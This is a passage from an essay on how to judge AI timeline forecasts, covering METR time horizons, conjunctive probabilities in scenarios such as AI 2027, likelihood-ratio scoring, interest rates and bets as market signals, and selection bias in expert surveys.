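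It is less clear how well the horizons describe ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside AI companies, which show models succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated such horizons more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gap would take two years to close at the rate horizons are now growing in METR's data, but Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly.

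The data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him on the size of the gap but less clearly on the trend. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of just under three hours, about a tenth of METR's. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, since an expert who already knows the code works faster than the people it times. In March the agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. METR's rate implies nearly a fourfold increase, which the figures neither confirm nor rule out.

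METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study turns out to be the slow part of AI research, a forecast based on coding horizons could be wrong about the intelligence explosion even if it got every horizon right.

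### Five steps at 80%

Suppose a scenario needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

Someone can therefore think each step is likely and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong. Adding a sixth step cannot make the story more probable, but people often feel that it does, because a detailed story is easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. Forecasters who read about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those who read only about a break, although any break that follows an invasion is also a break.

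In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defends the scenario by explaining that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely. On this view, a wrong detail about China or a company's valuation is unsurprising and provides little evidence about whether superintelligence is near. Pethokoukis (2026) takes almost the opposite view of *AI 2040* in *Superintelligence soon*, suggesting that one plainly absurd key premise entitles readers to treat the whole scenario as absurd. That goes too far, because a false step refutes the complete story but undermines only those other steps that depend on it.

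The same multiplication applies to hopeful stories. A reader of *AI 2040* noted that it seems to depend on political leaders accepting the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, and doubted that governments would then leave AI in private hands. A plan with many such requirements has a fairly low chance of working exactly as written.

Sceptics answer that if detail always counts against forecasters, their safest course is to say nothing definite, which deserves no credit. Likelihood ratios deal with this problem reasonably well. Suppose an advocate gives 95% to "AI will be much more important by 2030" and a sceptic gives it 90%. If it comes true, the ratio is barely above one. Suppose the advocate also gives the five-step scenario 33% and the sceptic gives it 5%. If all five steps happen, the ratio favours the advocate by nearly seven to one. If the scenario fails, it favours the sceptic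 by only 95 to 67, or 1.4 to one. Forecasters can therefore gain a lot when a specific forecast comes true and lose little when it fails, provided that they published an honest probability with it.

Readers can also score each step separately. If the forecaster's 80% figures are right and the steps are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least four of the five will happen. Getting four right would be a good result, and getting only one right would be a very bad one.

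Christiano's latest warning is hard to test because it gives no numerical probability. In November 2026 Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The deadline is May 2027, but "a reasonable chance" could mean anything from perhaps 5% to 40%. If he meant 10%, the absence of both events by then would be only weak evidence against his forecast. In 2022, by contrast, he gave separate probabilities for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and for one solving its hardest problem.

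### Why not bet on interest rates?

Some sceptics think that people who expect superintelligence soon should be making money from that belief. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect utopia or doom listen to people in the industry.

Interest rates are the most interesting indicator, because they should rise whether AI turns out well or badly. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect to be dead, they have less reason still. In a standard textbook model,

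real interest rate ≈ impatience + growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1%, expected growth at 2% a year and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 13%. No large government's inflation-linked bonds pay anything close to 13% or 31%, so investors as a group evidently do not expect either outcome soon.

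An advocate who thinks long-term real interest rates are too low can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back after the price falls. If the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2% to 5%, its price would drop by 58%. Declining such a trade looks a little like refusing a bet.

Advocates reply that the trade pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings, and that someone could be right about 2030 but run out of money in 2028. They add that money would be worth less to the winner in a world of great abundance, and nothing if everyone were dead. Even in the small market on the Olympiad, the reader who bet the price down to 40% complained that the money would be tied up for years.

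These replies explain why one advocate might not trade, but they explain less convincingly why hardly anyone does, including rich people and funds that could wait. Prices could still be wrong, since investors have never had to price anything like this, but an advocate who says so is claiming to know better than many people with money at stake.

Someone who expects extinction can still bet on it by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. For Yudkowsky, the bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% after inflation, he would have owed about $129, so the bet was worth taking only if he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 above 35%.

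The rise in AI companies' share prices fits the advocates' view but does little to separate it from the sceptics', because a sceptic who thinks AI is a very profitable normal technology would have bought the same shares. Anyone who bought them early has in effect won a bet. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in the six months after *AI 2027* appeared, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster offering.

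### Who answers the surveys

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, although part of the difference comes from asking about different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November | AI that fully automates AI research | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" |
| Lifland, April | AI that replaces a company's software engineers | Median mid-2030 |
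| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters, April–May | AI that beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Median 2047 |
| Experts, April–May | The same | Median 2050 |

Mowshowitz's figure comes from *Quickly, There's No Time*. The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), which defined a top professional as someone better than 90% of people in the occupation. Respondents had to assume that the milestone comes this century, and they answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs.

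Sceptics object that people who think superintelligence is nonsense don't answer surveys about it. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey gives them some support. It drew replies from 65% of the people at the general-AI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise, but from only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers and 10% of a Greek professional association. Half of those 29 gave 2050 or earlier as the date by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving. Depending on what the other 71 thought, the share among all 100 could have been anywhere from about 15% to 86%.

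The objection is weaker against the 2026 panel, because superforecasters qualify through their record on many kinds of questions rather than an interest in AI, and their median was three years earlier than the experts'. But they may have learned about AI from the same experts, and a good record on elections and wars might not mean they are good at forecasting AI.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that these forecasts depend mostly on beliefs about how technology develops over decades, such as whether exponential growth continues or levels off, and that knowing how a neural network works doesn't make anyone an expert on that. They want historians and others to count as experts too, though one of their own examples is a historian who extrapolated too far. Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production in the 1900s and predicted that progress would become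 "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Short-range forecasts are easier to check, and they have been both too high and too low. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The result was 81%, but they underestimated the AI companies' revenues by about half. Early in 2026 a METR researcher published forecasts for the year and within about a month thought the ones on software were much too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

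Survey organisers could measure the selection effect directly. They could randomly choose some of the researchers who ignored the first invitation, pay them enough that most would answer, and compare their forecast dates with those of the original respondents.
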